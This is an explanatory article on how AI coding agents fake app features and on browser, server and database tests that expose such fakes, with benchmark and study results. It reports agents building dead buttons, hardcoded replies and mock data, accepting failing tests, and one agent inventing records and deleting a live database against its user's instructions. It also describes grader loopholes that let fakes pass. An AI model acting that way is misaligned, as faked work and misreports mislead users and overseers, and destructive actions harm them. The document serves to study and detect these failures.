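The results are very different when the request spells out the behaviour. Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026), in *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, tested three agentic development environments, which are code editors with a coding agent that can change files and run commands. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf each built five apps three times: a note manager, a login module, a file-hosting app, a chat and a task queue that runs jobs in the background. The tools used Claude Sonnet 3.5 for these 45 apps, and repeating the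 note manager with a newer model brought the total to 48.

The prompts specified the server addresses the front end had to use, some of the fields in each record and a minimum number of automated tests. They also required every app to save its data, either in a small database or in files.

The researchers checked each app in six ways:

1. They installed and launched it from the agent's own instructions.
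2. They worked through the required features by hand in a browser.
3. They ran scripts that sent requests straight to the back end and checked the replies and the changes to stored data.
4. They created or changed data, stopped the app, restarted it and checked that the data were still there.
5. They ran the tests the agent had written.
6. They inspected the folder structure.

If anything failed, they sent the agent a list of the errors and repeated the checks, for up to 10 rounds.

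The restart would expose data held only in the server's memory, and the scripts would expose hardcoded responses and data kept only in local storage.

The published averages work out at 97 errors in the 45 apps:

| Area | Errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written by the agent | 48 | 49% |
| Back end and its server addresses | 30 | 31% |
| Front end | 17 | 18% |
| Persistence | 0 | 0% |
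| Folder structure | 0 | 0% |
| Other | 2 | 2% |

The zero for persistence is the most useful figure here because it comes from an actual restart. It shows that coding agents can reliably connect ordinary apps to storage when the prompt asks for it, but not that they never fail to. Even if the 45 apps were independent samples, a true failure rate of about 6% would produce no failures one time in twenty. The apps were nine versions each of five designs, so the uncertainty is larger.

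The 30 back-end errors are harder to interpret. Marceca and colleagues report that the back end often departed from the specification or mishandled requests, especially in apps with background work. Some of these errors could have been stubs or hardcoded responses, but the researchers sorted errors by where they occurred and don't say whether the agent had tried to write the real behaviour. The 31% is the back end's share of errors, so it doesn't measure how many apps had a broken back end or how often features were faked.

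None of the five apps was built around an outside payment or mail service, so the results provide little evidence about invented keys and imitation services.

The agents' own tests had the most errors. Agents sometimes gave up on writing good tests after a few failures, and in some cases they accepted failing tests. An owner who reads "all tests written" in a closing message therefore can't assume that the tests are good or that they pass.

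All the apps eventually passed, after an average of 1.1 to 1.7 rounds of correction, depending on the tool. People took about 12 minutes to check each app, longer than Copilot or Cursor took to generate one.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5, the average number of errors in the note manager fell from 2 to 0 in Copilot, from 6.3 to 2 in Cursor and from 3.7 to 0 in Windsurf. Marceca and colleagues repeated the test only on this simple app, so they can't say whether the task queue, which had the most back-end quality problems, improved as much.

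The written requirements probably explain part of the contrast with the screenshot experiment, but the two studies also used different models, apps and scoring methods, and the tools in this one could run their own code. A fair test would have the same agent build the same app twice, with and without the sentence "bookings must survive a restart".

### Failures that appear as an app changes

Users rarely send one complete specification. They ask for an app, try it and then ask for changes. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) studied this process with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable. Each system built a schedule for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Every app went through four scripted stages: a first version, an added feature, a reorganisation of the code and a final modification. The researchers wrote down what each app should do before the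 systems generated it, and checked the results by hand.

The researchers found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system. They don't say how many were fakes. Eleven of the failures involved a missing or incorrect link between a user's action and its effect, but this group includes ordinary bugs. In the image galleries, for example, clicking a thumbnail opened the wrong picture.

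Two of the failures they describe look like faked functionality under the definition used earlier:

- Task boards from Claude and DeepSeek had an archive area with the label "Move a card here to set aside". Dropping a card there did nothing, although a separate button did archive cards.
- DeepSeek's shop presented products as a stack of cards to swipe through, but swiping didn't bring up the next one.

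A third case is less clear. Lovable's speaker schedule lost the speakers and their time slots on reload. The prompt called the data "my speaker list", which suggests that the user expected to keep it, but the prompt was less explicit than the specifications in the previous study.

Other failures were regressions, meaning that a later request broke something that had worked before. After one prompt allowed several speakers to share a time slot, all three systems dropped the separate rule that each speaker could have only one slot. When the task board became a whiteboard, the cards in all three versions stopped showing their status.

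The study covers 12 combinations of app and system, which is too few to estimate a rate, and its scripted requests may differ from those of real users. It is useful for the kinds of failure it found, several of which arose when a current request conflicted with earlier ones. Single-prompt benchmarks can't capture these failures.

Vir and colleagues also built a tool, FlowCheck, whose results bear on how far anyone can trust a count of such failures. The user clicks on parts of the app to state a rule, such as "pressing this button must change that number". The tool turns the rule into a search of the source code and looks for a route through the program that breaks it. For the booking app, the rule would be:

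```text
P(w(slotsFree) | A(bookButton)) = 1
```

One kind of rule requires the program to update the number of free slots every time a user presses the "Book" button. Another requires the data to still be there after a reload.

To test the tool, the researchers had an agent introduce 30 faults into four working apps. FlowCheck flagged all 30 without a false alarm. Three language models looked for the same faults with prompts of increasing detail, and the best combination of model and prompt found 26. The models were good at spotting a wrong value in a short piece of code, but worse at finding faults on a rarely used path or faults caused by two buttons affecting each other. Sometimes a model found the faulty line but dismissed it. In one shop app, the "favourite" button failed to save for one class of customer, and the model treated that part of the code as unused.

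FlowCheck had an advantage because the faults broke rules that the researchers had already written for it. It also can't fully check apps built with React, which many generated apps use. The models' results are still a reason for caution about estimating a rate by having a language model read a large collection of generated apps. The models missed some planted faults even when the prompt described the app's features, and in real apps nobody knows how many faults there are to find.

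### Mocks in tests written by agents

Large-scale figures do exist for a related habit, the use of mocks in tests. A mock replaces a real part of the program, such as a database or a mail service, during a test. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of code changes) made in 2025 in 2,168 public repositories. They identified agents' commits by the author and co-author names, and looked for mocks by searching test files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake".

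| | Commits that changed tests | Of these, commits that added mocks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 11,035 | 3,934 | 36% |
| Others | 158,326 | 40,966 | 26% |

Both percentages are shares of the commits that changed tests. The paper's abstract gives the 36% as a share of agents' commits in general, but the share of all 48,563 agent commits would be about 8%.

Part of the difference may come from the kinds of projects in which people use agents. The gap was smaller within the same repositories. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the typical share was 36% for agents and 28% for others. In those with 10 to 49, it was 27% and 24%, a difference that Hora and Robbes consider negligible in size. The figures for others may also include agents' work, because a developer can commit an agent's code without naming the agent.

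A mock in a test is not a fake feature. Suppose the booking app sends real receipts through a mail service. Its developers don't want to email a customer every time they run the tests, so they might write this with the testing tool Jest:

```js
import { book } from "./bookings";
import { sendReceipt } from "./mail";

jest.mock("./mail");

test("a booking sends one receipt", async () => {
  await book("Ada", "09:00");
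  expect(sendReceipt).toHaveBeenCalledTimes(1);
});
```

The line with `jest.mock` replaces the mail code while this test runs. The app that customers use still contains the real code, and nobody receives a false message. The test checks only whether making a booking calls the function that sends receipts, and it runs quickly without a network connection.

This test doesn't show that receipts arrive. It would pass even if `sendReceipt` were a stub that did nothing, because the test never runs that function. A high share of mocks therefore means that an agent's passing tests may be weaker evidence about the finished app, but not that the app contains more fakes. To find fakes, a grader needs at least one test in which the real parts work together.

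### Reports from developers

Individual reports offer evidence, missing from the larger studies, that faked features reach people building something for their own use. In the best-known case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, publicly reported that the agent had invented data, including records of people who didn't exist, and had deleted a live database against his instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, which was a separate failure from the invented records.

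Lemkin, Sadogursky and the user on Google's forum were watching closely and knew what their data should look like. Each could check the app against something outside it, which makes their reports credible as individual cases.

Other cases come from public transcripts of people building apps with agents, which Vir and colleagues examined. In one, the agent built search and history pages without creating the database tables they needed. Those pages could count as fakes if they appeared to work. In another, a game stayed on "loading" forever because a result never reached the screen. That is an ordinary failure, since the player can see that the game never starts.

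Such reports can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many apps the same agents built without a problem. People are also more likely to write about a striking failure than about an app that worked, which makes fakes seem more common than they are. But the most successful fakes go unreported because their owners haven't noticed them, which makes fakes seem less common than they are. Nobody can tell from the reports alone which effect is larger.

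To estimate reliably how often agents fake features, researchers would need a sample of ordinary requests chosen before anyone saw the resulting apps. They would have to test every requested feature, including its effects on the server and on other users, and then read the code behind each failure to see whether the agent had attempted the behaviour. They would also need the agent's closing message, to exclude any gaps it had reported. Benchmarks such as Vibe Code Bench and FullStack-Bench already test requested features in many apps, but a failed test can come from a bug or a fake.

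## Tests through the interface that a fake cannot easily pass

A booking test that checks only for the words "Booking confirmed" passes a page that only prints them. Six additions to the test catch most such fakes from the browser, before anyone reads the code or opens the database.

| Addition to the test | Fakes it exposes | Fakes that survive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enter a random value and read it back on another page | Dead buttons, success messages with no request, lists of mock data, most hardcoded server replies | Data in page memory or local storage, stubs, silent fallbacks, imitated services |
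| 2. Reload the page | Data in page memory | Data in local storage, stubs, fallbacks, imitated services |
| 3. Open a second browser session as another user | Data in local storage | Data in the server's memory, stubs, fallbacks, imitated services |
| 4. Restart the server and use a fresh browser | Data in the server's memory | Stubs, fallbacks, imitated services |
| 5. Send two inputs that must give different outputs | Fixed prices, summaries and other answers; a fallback that is running at the time | Stubs that neither input reaches, dormant fallbacks, imitated services |
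| 6. Try an action that the app must refuse | Stubs in place of checks | Stubs in features nobody tried, dormant fallbacks, imitated services |

The steps are ordered by total effort. Testers can reuse one script in the first four steps for almost anything an app saves. The last two steps run in seconds, but somebody first has to work out the right answers from the request. Only the fourth step requires the tester to be able to restart the server.

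How many of the steps apply depends on the request. A notes app for one phone has to keep its notes after a reload, but it may keep them in local storage, so the third step would fail an app that works.

The first three steps fit into one Playwright script. Here `signIn` stands for a few lines that log a user in, and `newContext` opens a browser session with no saved data.

```js
test("a booking reaches a colleague", async ({ browser }) => {
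  const name = "Ada-" + crypto.randomUUID().slice(0, 8);

  const ada = await (await browser.newContext()).newPage();
  await signIn(ada, "ada@example.com");
  await ada.goto("/rooms/blue");
  await ada.getByLabel("Name").fill(name);
  await ada.getByRole("button", { name: "Book" }).click();
  await expect(ada.getByText("Booking confirmed")).toBeVisible();

  await ada.getByRole("link", { name: "Today's bookings" }).click();
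  await expect(ada.getByText(name)).toBeVisible();   // step 1
  await ada.reload();
  await expect(ada.getByText(name)).toBeVisible();   // step 2

  const ben = await (await browser.newContext()).newPage();
  await signIn(ben, "ben@example.com");
  await ben.goto("/bookings");
  await expect(ben.getByText(name)).toBeVisible();   // step 3
});
```

### 1. A random value on another page

The script generates a new name on every run, such as "Ada-3f9c27b1". The coding agent can't have written that name into the app, because the name didn't exist when the agent finished. Eight hexadecimal characters give about 4.3 billion possible names, so a list of invented bookings won't contain the right one by luck.

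The script looks for the name on a different page because a fake can easily copy it from the booking form into a message like "Booked for Ada-3f9c27b1". The list on another page can show the name only if some part of the app has kept it.

That part may still be the open page's memory. The script follows a link to the second page because opening it by its URL would reload the app and combine this step with the next one.

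### 2. A reload

The reload takes one line of code and a second or two. It is useful only with the random value, because mock data also come back unchanged after every reload.

A working app can fail the reload test if it shows a change before saving it, because a reload in between loses the booking. The script therefore waits for "Booking confirmed" before reloading. If the name still disappears, the tester can repeat the test with a pause of a few seconds before the reload. If the booking then survives, the app probably confirmed it too early, which is a smaller fault than never saving it.

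### 3. A second user in a second browser

The second user needs a separate browser session as well as a separate account. Two ordinary tabs share local storage, as do two accounts used in turn in the same window, so a fake could pass in either case.

This step can also test privacy. If the app has private notes, Ben should not find Ada's, so a server that shows every record to everyone fails.

### 4. A server restart

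A server can keep its data in memory too:

```js
const bookings = [];

app.post("/api/bookings", (req, res) => {
  bookings.push(req.body);
  res.status(201).json({ slotsLeft: 3 - bookings.length });
});
```

All visitors share the same list, so this app can pass the first three steps. But the list vanishes when the program stops, which happens at every update or crash. The tester therefore restarts the server and looks for the booking in a fresh browser, because the old browser might still have its own copy and could send it back to the server.

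The restart must not delete data that the app saved properly. With Docker Compose, a tool that starts the parts of an app together in containers, `docker compose restart` stops and starts the programs but keeps their files. `docker compose down -v` removes the containers and their storage, so even a real database can come back empty. An app can also fail this test because of a bug that reloads its sample data at every start and overwrites the bookings.

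Coding agents may rarely fail this step when the request is explicit. None of the 45 apps that Marceca and colleagues built from detailed specifications lost its data when restarted.

### 5. Two inputs with different answers

Some features return an answer without saving anything, so a grader can't test them by reloading the page and looking for a record. The journal app that DAPLab described gave the same "AI summary" for every entry. A grader can expose this by submitting two different entries, such as one about a lost dog and one about a new job, and comparing the summaries. In the booking app, two bookings should take the count from 3 to 2 and then to 1.

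The tester has to specify how the outputs should differ. A fake that picks one of five stock summaries at random will often return two different texts, but neither will mention the dog. If the test only checks that the outputs differ, a fake payment service passes even more easily, because it generates a new reference number for each payment.

Questions with only two possible answers need more than one probe. Suppose the app shows whether a slot is free. Before each probe, the tester flips a coin and, on heads, books the slot from another account. An app that always answers "free" is right half the time, so its chance of surviving $k$ independent probes is:

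$$P(\text{survives } k \text{ probes}) = \frac{1}{2^k}$$

The app has a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of passing five probes and a 1 in 1,024 chance (about 0.1%) of passing ten. These figures assume a 50% chance of passing each probe. If 80% of the probed slots are free, the same app's chance of passing all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

Probing one slot that is certainly free and one that is certainly taken would be enough to catch a constant answer. The random order protects against a fake that returns answers in a sequence the agent learned from earlier runs of the same test. This matters mostly when the test also serves as a training reward.

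Running more probes won't expose an app that processes its input correctly but in the wrong place, such as the browser. An app that keeps all its bookings in local storage will pass a thousand probes if they all come from one browser.

### 6. An action the app must refuse

The availability stub described earlier always returned "yes", so two people could book the Blue Room for 9:00. A tester exposes it by trying to do exactly that:

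```js
await ada.goto("/rooms/blue");
await ben.goto("/rooms/blue");      // both pages show 09:00 as free
await book(ada, "09:00");
await book(ben, "09:00");
await expect(ben.getByText("Slot already taken")).toBeVisible();
```

Both users open the page before either books. If Ben opened it later, the app might hide the 9:00 slot, and the test would never reach the check on the server. After the refusal, the tester should open the list of bookings and confirm that it shows Ada at 9:00 and not Ben, because an app can print the error and save the second booking anyway.

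An app that refuses everything would pass a test that tries only forbidden actions, so each forbidden action needs to be paired with a similar one that is allowed. A published test from Vibe Code Bench does this for a small social network called Zeeter, which limits posts to 280 characters. The tester tries to publish a post of 281 characters, which the app must block, and then one of 280, which it must accept.

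Fakes that involve other companies can pass all six steps. Someone has to open the guest's inbox to check that a receipt arrived, and look at the payment company's own list of payments to check that a deposit went through. To detect a silent fallback, the tester has to cut the real connection.

### Replit's self-testing agent

In September 2025, Replit launched Agent 3, a version of its coding agent that runs tests like these while it is still working on an app. *Enabling Agent 3 to Self-Test at Scale with REPL-Based Verification*, a post by Zhong, Zhao and Carelli that Replit published that December, explains the design of the testing system. The tests target what Replit calls "Potemkin interfaces".

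Replit's president, Michele Catasta, calls the same thing "painted doors". *The 3 Pillars of Autonomy* (Catasta, 2025) gives the examples of a button without a handler and a screen that shows mock data instead of database records. In Replit's internal evaluations, more than 30% of individual features were broken when the agent first connected them, and almost every app had at least one broken feature. These figures are consistent, because if each of an app's ten features independently had a 30% chance of being broken, only about 3% of such apps would have no broken features.

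Those are a vendor's own figures. Catasta gives no sample size or test procedure, and "broken" includes ordinary bugs. The figures also describe features before testing and repair, so they don't measure what customers received.

Replit first relied on its users to find the faults, but they didn't want to click through every button, so the company looked for a way to automate the work. One common design gives a browser agent a short menu of actions, such as "click", "fill in a form" and "open a tab". Catasta objects that real apps always contain some interaction that the menu lacks. Replit's testing agent instead writes Playwright code, which can combine actions freely. The agent can also read the logs, query the database and call the server directly, and it uses screenshots when those methods fail.

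The code runs in a REPL, a session that executes one piece of code at a time and remembers the results. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the approach with a booking test in two browser tabs. The agent can open both tabs, book in the first, look at the result and then write the code for the second. The tabs stay open and the variables keep their values, so the agent doesn't have to sign in again and repeat every earlier step. This makes it easy to test for double bookings. But the test would catch data kept in local storage only if the tabs belonged to separate browser sessions.

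Replit uses a separate agent for testing. In its early attempts, one agent both wrote the app and operated the browser, and Catasta reports that the mixture of code changes and browser observations confused it. Now the main agent decides when to test, a second agent runs the test in a fresh context, and only the second agent's last observation goes back to the main agent. The result also no longer depends entirely on the main agent's claim that a feature works.

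Zhong and colleagues report a median cost of $0.20 per testing session. Catasta describes the method as roughly ten times cheaper and faster than operating the app from screenshots, but Replit claimed in its launch announcement that it was ten times cheaper and only three times faster. Replit sells both the agent and the testing, and these figures don't measure how many fakes a session finds.

A feature may not have been through such a test. According to Replit's *App Testing* documentation, the agent tests only when it judges that enough has changed. Testing works only for web apps built in full-stack JavaScript or with the Python tool Streamlit, and it stays off in Lite mode. If the test reaches a login the agent can't complete, the user has ten minutes to step in before the agent moves on.

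The documentation advises users to name the critical steps they want tested. A customer could write "book a slot, reload, then check it from a second account in a new browser" and then watch the video replay to see whether the agent did so. The agent can also rerun saved scripts after each change to the app and catch regressions like those Vir and colleagues found.

Some independent evidence links self-testing to better apps. Tran and colleagues compared 16 models on Vibe Code Bench and found a correlation of 0.72 between a model's score and the number of times it used a browser while building. GPT-5.2 used the browser 26.4 times per app and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex used it 9.4 times and scored 37.9%. Stronger models may simply test more, so the correlation can't show how much the testing contributed.

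### How Vibe Code Bench grades

Vibe Code Bench tests apps through their interfaces. It has 100 app specifications with 964 workflows, which contain 10,131 substeps in total, about ten and a half per workflow. The published scores come from a held-out test set made up of half the specifications.

The tests had to work for apps with very different code. Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, writes that the team first wanted ordinary unit tests, but nobody could write them without knowing the names and structure of the code in advance. Prescribing those names would have made the requests unlike anything a real user writes. The team also had language models generate Playwright scripts for each finished app, but eventually used only a browser agent because its results agreed well with those of human testers.

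Each workflow starts in a fresh browser session with its own accounts and data. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, gets up to 100 actions to carry out the substeps and marks each substep as passed or failed.

To check these marks, Tran and colleagues had people repeat 1,401 substeps on 18 apps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human reviewers on 86.4% of the substeps, and the reviewers agreed with one another on 88.6% to 93.6%. GPT-5.2 in the same role agreed with the reviewers on only 36.1%. It cost 9 cents per workflow, against $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it disagreed with people too often to be useful. Anyone who builds a grader like this needs to test it before trusting its scores.

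### What the 90% threshold allows

The paper confirms that a workflow passes with at least 90% of its substeps, although Krishnan writes "over 90%". Under his wording, a ten-step workflow with one failure would not pass. For a workflow with $n$ substeps, the paper's rule allows this many failures:

$$f_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. A workflow with nine substeps allows no failure, and one with 11 allows one, since 10 out of 11 is 90.9%. If an 11-step booking test ends with "reload and check that the booking is still there", an app can lose every booking and still pass.

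The published tests for Zeeter contain a real example. Its specification asks for a page that notifies members when someone follows them or likes or comments on their posts. Two of the ten published workflows test this, one for follows and one for likes and comments. Each has 11 substeps, and only the last checks that a notification has arrived. An app whose notifications page is always empty could therefore pass all ten workflows and score 100%.

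By contrast, the test of the 280-character limit has six substeps and the test of what visitors may do without an account has nine, and neither allows any failure. How strict a check is depends on how many routine steps, such as signing in and out, happen to surround it.

Krishnan explains that the team based the threshold on how often human testers agreed with one another. Suppose an evaluator wrongly fails 5% of working substeps. A flawless app would then pass an 11-step workflow only 57% of the time if every step had to pass, but 90% of the time if one failure were allowed.

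A grader can keep most of this benefit and still catch the empty notifications page by requiring the app to pass the decisive step and allowing one failure among the other ten. Under the same assumptions, a flawless app passes 87% of the time, which is 3 percentage points lower than without the compulsory step. Repeating the decisive step after a failure would reduce that difference.

### How ViBench grades, and its rise from 45.7% to 87.8%

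*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) is a similar benchmark from Replit and Georgian, an investment firm with a stake in Replit. Its tasks come from 15 apps that Replit's customers had built. In some tasks the agent builds a new app, and in others it adds a feature to an existing one. The requests describe only what the user should be able to do, and the agent chooses the database, framework and layout.

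Each request comes with a test plan in plain English. For an app that runs the party game Mafia, the evaluator plays a round to see whether the rules work. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's own account, describes the evaluator as an agent that writes Playwright code in a notebook and discovers the app's structure as it goes, much like Replit's testing agent. The evaluator can handle uploaded files, simulate a lost connection and test apps that keep several customers' data separate. These abilities cover more of the six steps than one browser window can, if the test plans use them.

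Zhong and colleagues report that the evaluator agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps. The figure on Vibe Code Bench was 86.4%, but the apps, steps and reviewers were different, so comparing the two doesn't show which method is better.

The scores rose quickly. In the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 came first of nine models with 45.7%. Vaezipoor, in *Vibe Check*, reports that by May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 87.8% and GPT-5.5 86.5%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, for three reasons:

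- The paper used 15 apps and the later results 24.
- The paper's tasks included both new apps and added features, while the later results cover only new apps.
- The paper counted an app as a success only if it was fully correct at the first attempt. Vaezipoor writes that Opus 4.6 passed 45.7% of its "tasks" but that Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of its "tests", which may be a more lenient measure.

The last difference could be large. If an app has ten tests and passes each with a probability of 92.5%, independently of the others, it passes all ten only 46% of the time, so it would score 46% by the first measure and 92.5% by the second. Vaezipoor's wording doesn't make it entirely clear whether the measure changed, so the 42-point rise can't serve as an estimate of how much the models improved.

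Vibe Code Bench is a cleaner comparison because both models had the same tasks and tools. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.57% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.72%, a rise of 25 points. The improvement is real, though probably smaller than in the ViBench results. On 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Vibe Code Bench leaderboard with 93.77%.

### What a high score leaves open

A score above 90% rules out the crudest fakes in most of the tested features. An app full of dead buttons or fixed lists can't sign up a new member, publish that member's post and find it again in a search.

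Some fakes can be detected only with a second browser session. The Zeeter specification requires all key workflows to run in one browser session, and its tests switch users by signing out and in again. An app that kept every account, post and notification in local storage could pass all ten published workflows, even though people on different computers would never see each other's posts. Opening a new session for the second user within a workflow would catch this fake. Starting a fresh session for each workflow would not, because each workflow creates its own accounts and none checks for data from an earlier one. The ten workflows also never restart the server.

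The benchmarks also don't count fakes separately. When Tran and colleagues sorted the failed workflows of apps that had started, 46.7% fell under "missing feature" and only 1.9% under wrong data or faulty back-end logic. A button that shows a false success message could count as a missing feature once the evaluator noticed that nothing had happened. The back-end share may be small partly because an evaluator can see little of the back end from a browser.

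Replit runs ViBench about ten times a week to decide which changes to its agent to release, according to Vaezipoor. ZenML points out that an evaluator with abilities similar to the builder's may miss the same faults the builder does. If so, a team that repeatedly keeps the changes with the best scores could accumulate changes that produce fakes the evaluator can't detect.

The instructions in Vibe Code Bench are stricter than those most users write. Its prompt has a section headed "Absolutely No Mocks or Stubs", which forbids fixed success messages for payments and requires agents to send real test emails. The benchmark supplies working keys for the database, payment and mail services. If a feature needs any other service, the agent must leave the feature out or show a "missing service" error. The scores therefore describe agents that were clearly told not to fake features and had little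 need to. A user who asks for a booking app in three sentences, without supplying any keys, gives the agent no such instruction and more reason to fake.

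## Checking requests, server responses and stored data

A real booking leaves several traces: a request from the browser, a reply from the server, entries in the database log and a new row in the bookings table. A grader with access to the server and the database can check for each of them. Most fakes caught this way would also fail one of the browser tests described earlier, but the traces show which part of the app is missing. They can also reveal, without a server restart, that data is held in the server's memory instead of the database.

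| Check | Fakes it exposes | Fakes that survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Record the request a click sends | Dead buttons, success messages with no request, data in page memory or local storage | Hardcoded server replies, stubs, fallbacks, imitated services |
| Call the server directly | Hardcoded replies, stubs in place of the server's checks | Data in the server's memory, imitated services, pages that ignore the server |
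| Read the database log | Hardcoded replies, data in the server's memory | Some stubs, imitated services |
| Inspect the stored rows | The same as the log, plus failed writes and wrong values | Stubs in place of checks, imitated services |

### The request and the reply

Playwright can record the requests a page sends. In this script, `book` stands for the lines that fill in the form and press the button, and `name` is a random value as before.

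```js
const sent = [];
page.on("request", r => sent.push(r.postData() ?? ""));

await book(page, name, "09:00");
await expect(page.getByText("Booking confirmed")).toBeVisible();
expect(sent.some(body => body.includes(name))).toBe(true);
```

The test fails if the page prints "Booking confirmed" by itself or saves the booking only in local storage. The test checks requests for the name because many pages also send requests unrelated to the click, such as visitor statistics. A few working apps also fail. For example, a chat app may send its messages over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open, and Playwright reports that traffic separately.

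A request proves only that the page sent something. The server could still ignore it and return a hardcoded response, so the tester next calls the server without the page:

```js
test("the server keeps a booking and refuses a second", async ({ request }) => {
  const slot = { room: "blue", slot: "09:00" };
  const first = await request.post("/api/bookings", { data: { ...slot, name } });
  expect(first.ok()).toBe(true);

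  const list = await request.get("/api/bookings");
  expect(await list.text()).toContain(name);

  const second = await request.post("/api/bookings", { data: { ...slot, name: "Ben" } });
  expect(second.ok()).toBe(false);
});
```

The hardcoded endpoint fails when the test reads the list back, and the availability stub fails when the test books the same slot again. The direct call reaches the server's check even if the page hides taken slots.

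The tester has to know the server's addresses. In Marceca and colleagues' work, the request for the app prescribed them. Otherwise, the tester can copy them from recorded requests to the server or find them in the code. Coding agents can run the same checks while they work. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one tool for calling a server and another for querying a database, but only for tasks on full-stack apps.

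Calling the server directly can't show that the page uses it. If "Today's bookings" lists mock data, the server can pass every check in the script while the office manager still sees three invented names.

### The database log and the stored rows

PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, can write every command it receives to a log. After a real booking, the new entries might look like this:

```text
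SELECT count(*) FROM bookings WHERE room = 'blue' AND slot = '09:00'
INSERT INTO bookings (room, slot, name) VALUES ('blue', '09:00', 'Ada-3f9c27b1')
SELECT count(*) FROM bookings WHERE room = 'blue'
```

The first command checks whether the slot is free, the second saves the booking, and the third counts the bookings for the page. A server with a hardcoded response leaves no entries. With the availability stub, the first entry is missing. That is a reason to try a double booking, but it doesn't prove the check is faked, because a well-built app can rely on a database rule that prevents two rows from sharing a room and a slot.

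The log lists commands, and a command can fail. The database may reject the `INSERT`, or undo it a moment later because another step went wrong. To find out what was actually saved, the tester has to look at the rows. Replit's testing agent can do this with read-only queries. A tester who doesn't know the table names can export the whole database as text and search it:

```bash
pg_dump app | grep Ada-3f9c27b1
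```

One matching row with the right room and time is good evidence that the app saved the booking. If the search finds nothing, the tester should check where the app keeps its data before calling the booking feature fake, since the app might use a file or a second database.

Changes to existing records need more careful checking than new records. Suppose Ada moves her booking from 9:00 to 11:00 and the page shows "Booking updated". The app may have left the old row unchanged, or it may have added a second row and blocked both slots. In *LiveUIBench*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) read a record back by its permanent identifier after each step to check whether the value changed and whether the app edited the original record or replaced it. They also point out that a mistake can persist when the user returns. If the app saved the wrong time, a reload will show the wrong time again.

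Their results also show the risk of checking only the data. In the apps they tested, a language model interprets each click and carries it out on simulated services such as email and a to-do list. Sometimes the screen passed its checks and the service records failed, but more often the records passed and the screen failed. Grok 4.6, the best of the models, passed 76.6% of the individual checks but completed only 19.6% of the 500 tasks. These rates don't apply to ordinary generated apps, which run fixed code, but an ordinary app can also save a booking correctly and then fail to show it.

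*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, includes a related instruction for the agent to verify a change through whatever another program would read, and to trust that over the underlying row if the two disagree. In the booking app, the row matters because it makes a colleague's page show the slot as taken. The app could write every booking to a table that no page reads, so a grader needs to check both the row and the colleague's page.

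### FullStack-Bench and its database rule

Lu and colleagues combined several of these checks in FullStack-Bench. They took its 101 written requests for websites and 647 front-end tests from WebGen-Bench. They added 604 back-end tests and 389 database tests, which a language model drafted and people refined.

In a front-end test, a browser agent gets up to 15 actions to carry out a task and answers yes, partial or no. A partial result earns half a point. The benchmark also collects everything the database logged during the session and asks the agent whether the entries fit the task, and the result counts only if they do. For example, submitting a form should produce a write, and a search should produce a read.

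To test the back end, another agent reads the code to find the server's addresses, sends requests to them and judges the replies. It answers yes or no, and the same rule about the log applies.

This rule lets Lu and colleagues score each app twice, with and without the log. They compared six agent systems that all used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. One of the six, FullStack-Dev, is their own. The figures for each test are percentages of the available points, and "lost" is the share of those points that disappeared when the log had to fit:

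| System | Back end, replies only | Back end, log must fit | Lost | Front end, screen only | Front end, log must fit | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullStack-Dev | 83.4 | 77.8 | 7% | 67.8 | 64.7 | 5% |
| WebGen-Agent | 67.2 | 39.6 | 41% | 61.4 | 56.0 | 9% |
| OpenHands | 64.9 | 35.8 | 45% | 45.1 | 40.4 | 10% |
| Qwen-Code | 59.3 | 25.8 | 56% | 39.9 | 36.2 | 9% |
| TDDev | 41.2 | 10.8 | 74% | 23.3 | 21.8 | 6% |
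| Bolt.diy | 35.9 | 12.7 | 65% | 22.8 | 20.3 | 11% |

For WebGen-Agent's back end, the calculation is:

$$\frac{67.2 - 39.6}{67.2} = 0.41$$

WebGen-Agent passed about 406 of 604 back-end tests when only the server's response was checked, and about 239 when the log also had to match. It trailed FullStack-Dev by 16 percentage points on responses alone and by 38 when the log was included.

The five other systems had instructions to build a back end. Lu and colleagues had also forbidden hardcoded or mock data, provided the connection details of a PostgreSQL database, and required every data operation to use it. With a smaller version of the model, these systems still lost between 34% and 53% of their back-end passes, while FullStack-Dev lost 15%.

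The same team designed FullStack-Dev and the benchmark, so the benchmark may favour the kind of app FullStack-Dev builds. For example, FullStack-Dev starts from a fixed template with its database settings already in place, which could explain part of its lead. Qwen3-Coder-480B dates from 2025 and is much weaker than today's best models, so the table is better evidence about graders than about how often current agents fake a back end.

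### Whether the lost passes were fakes

A lost pass means that the server's reply looked right but the log didn't contain what the judge expected. A fake would cause this, but so could an app that stores its data somewhere else or a mistake by the judge.

A server that keeps bookings in a file can accept a booking, return it on request and keep it through a restart without using PostgreSQL. This breaks the instruction about the database, but the feature works for the user. A server that keeps bookings in memory also answers correctly, but only until someone restarts it. Lu and colleagues don't count these cases separately. Restarting the server and repeating the read would have distinguished them.

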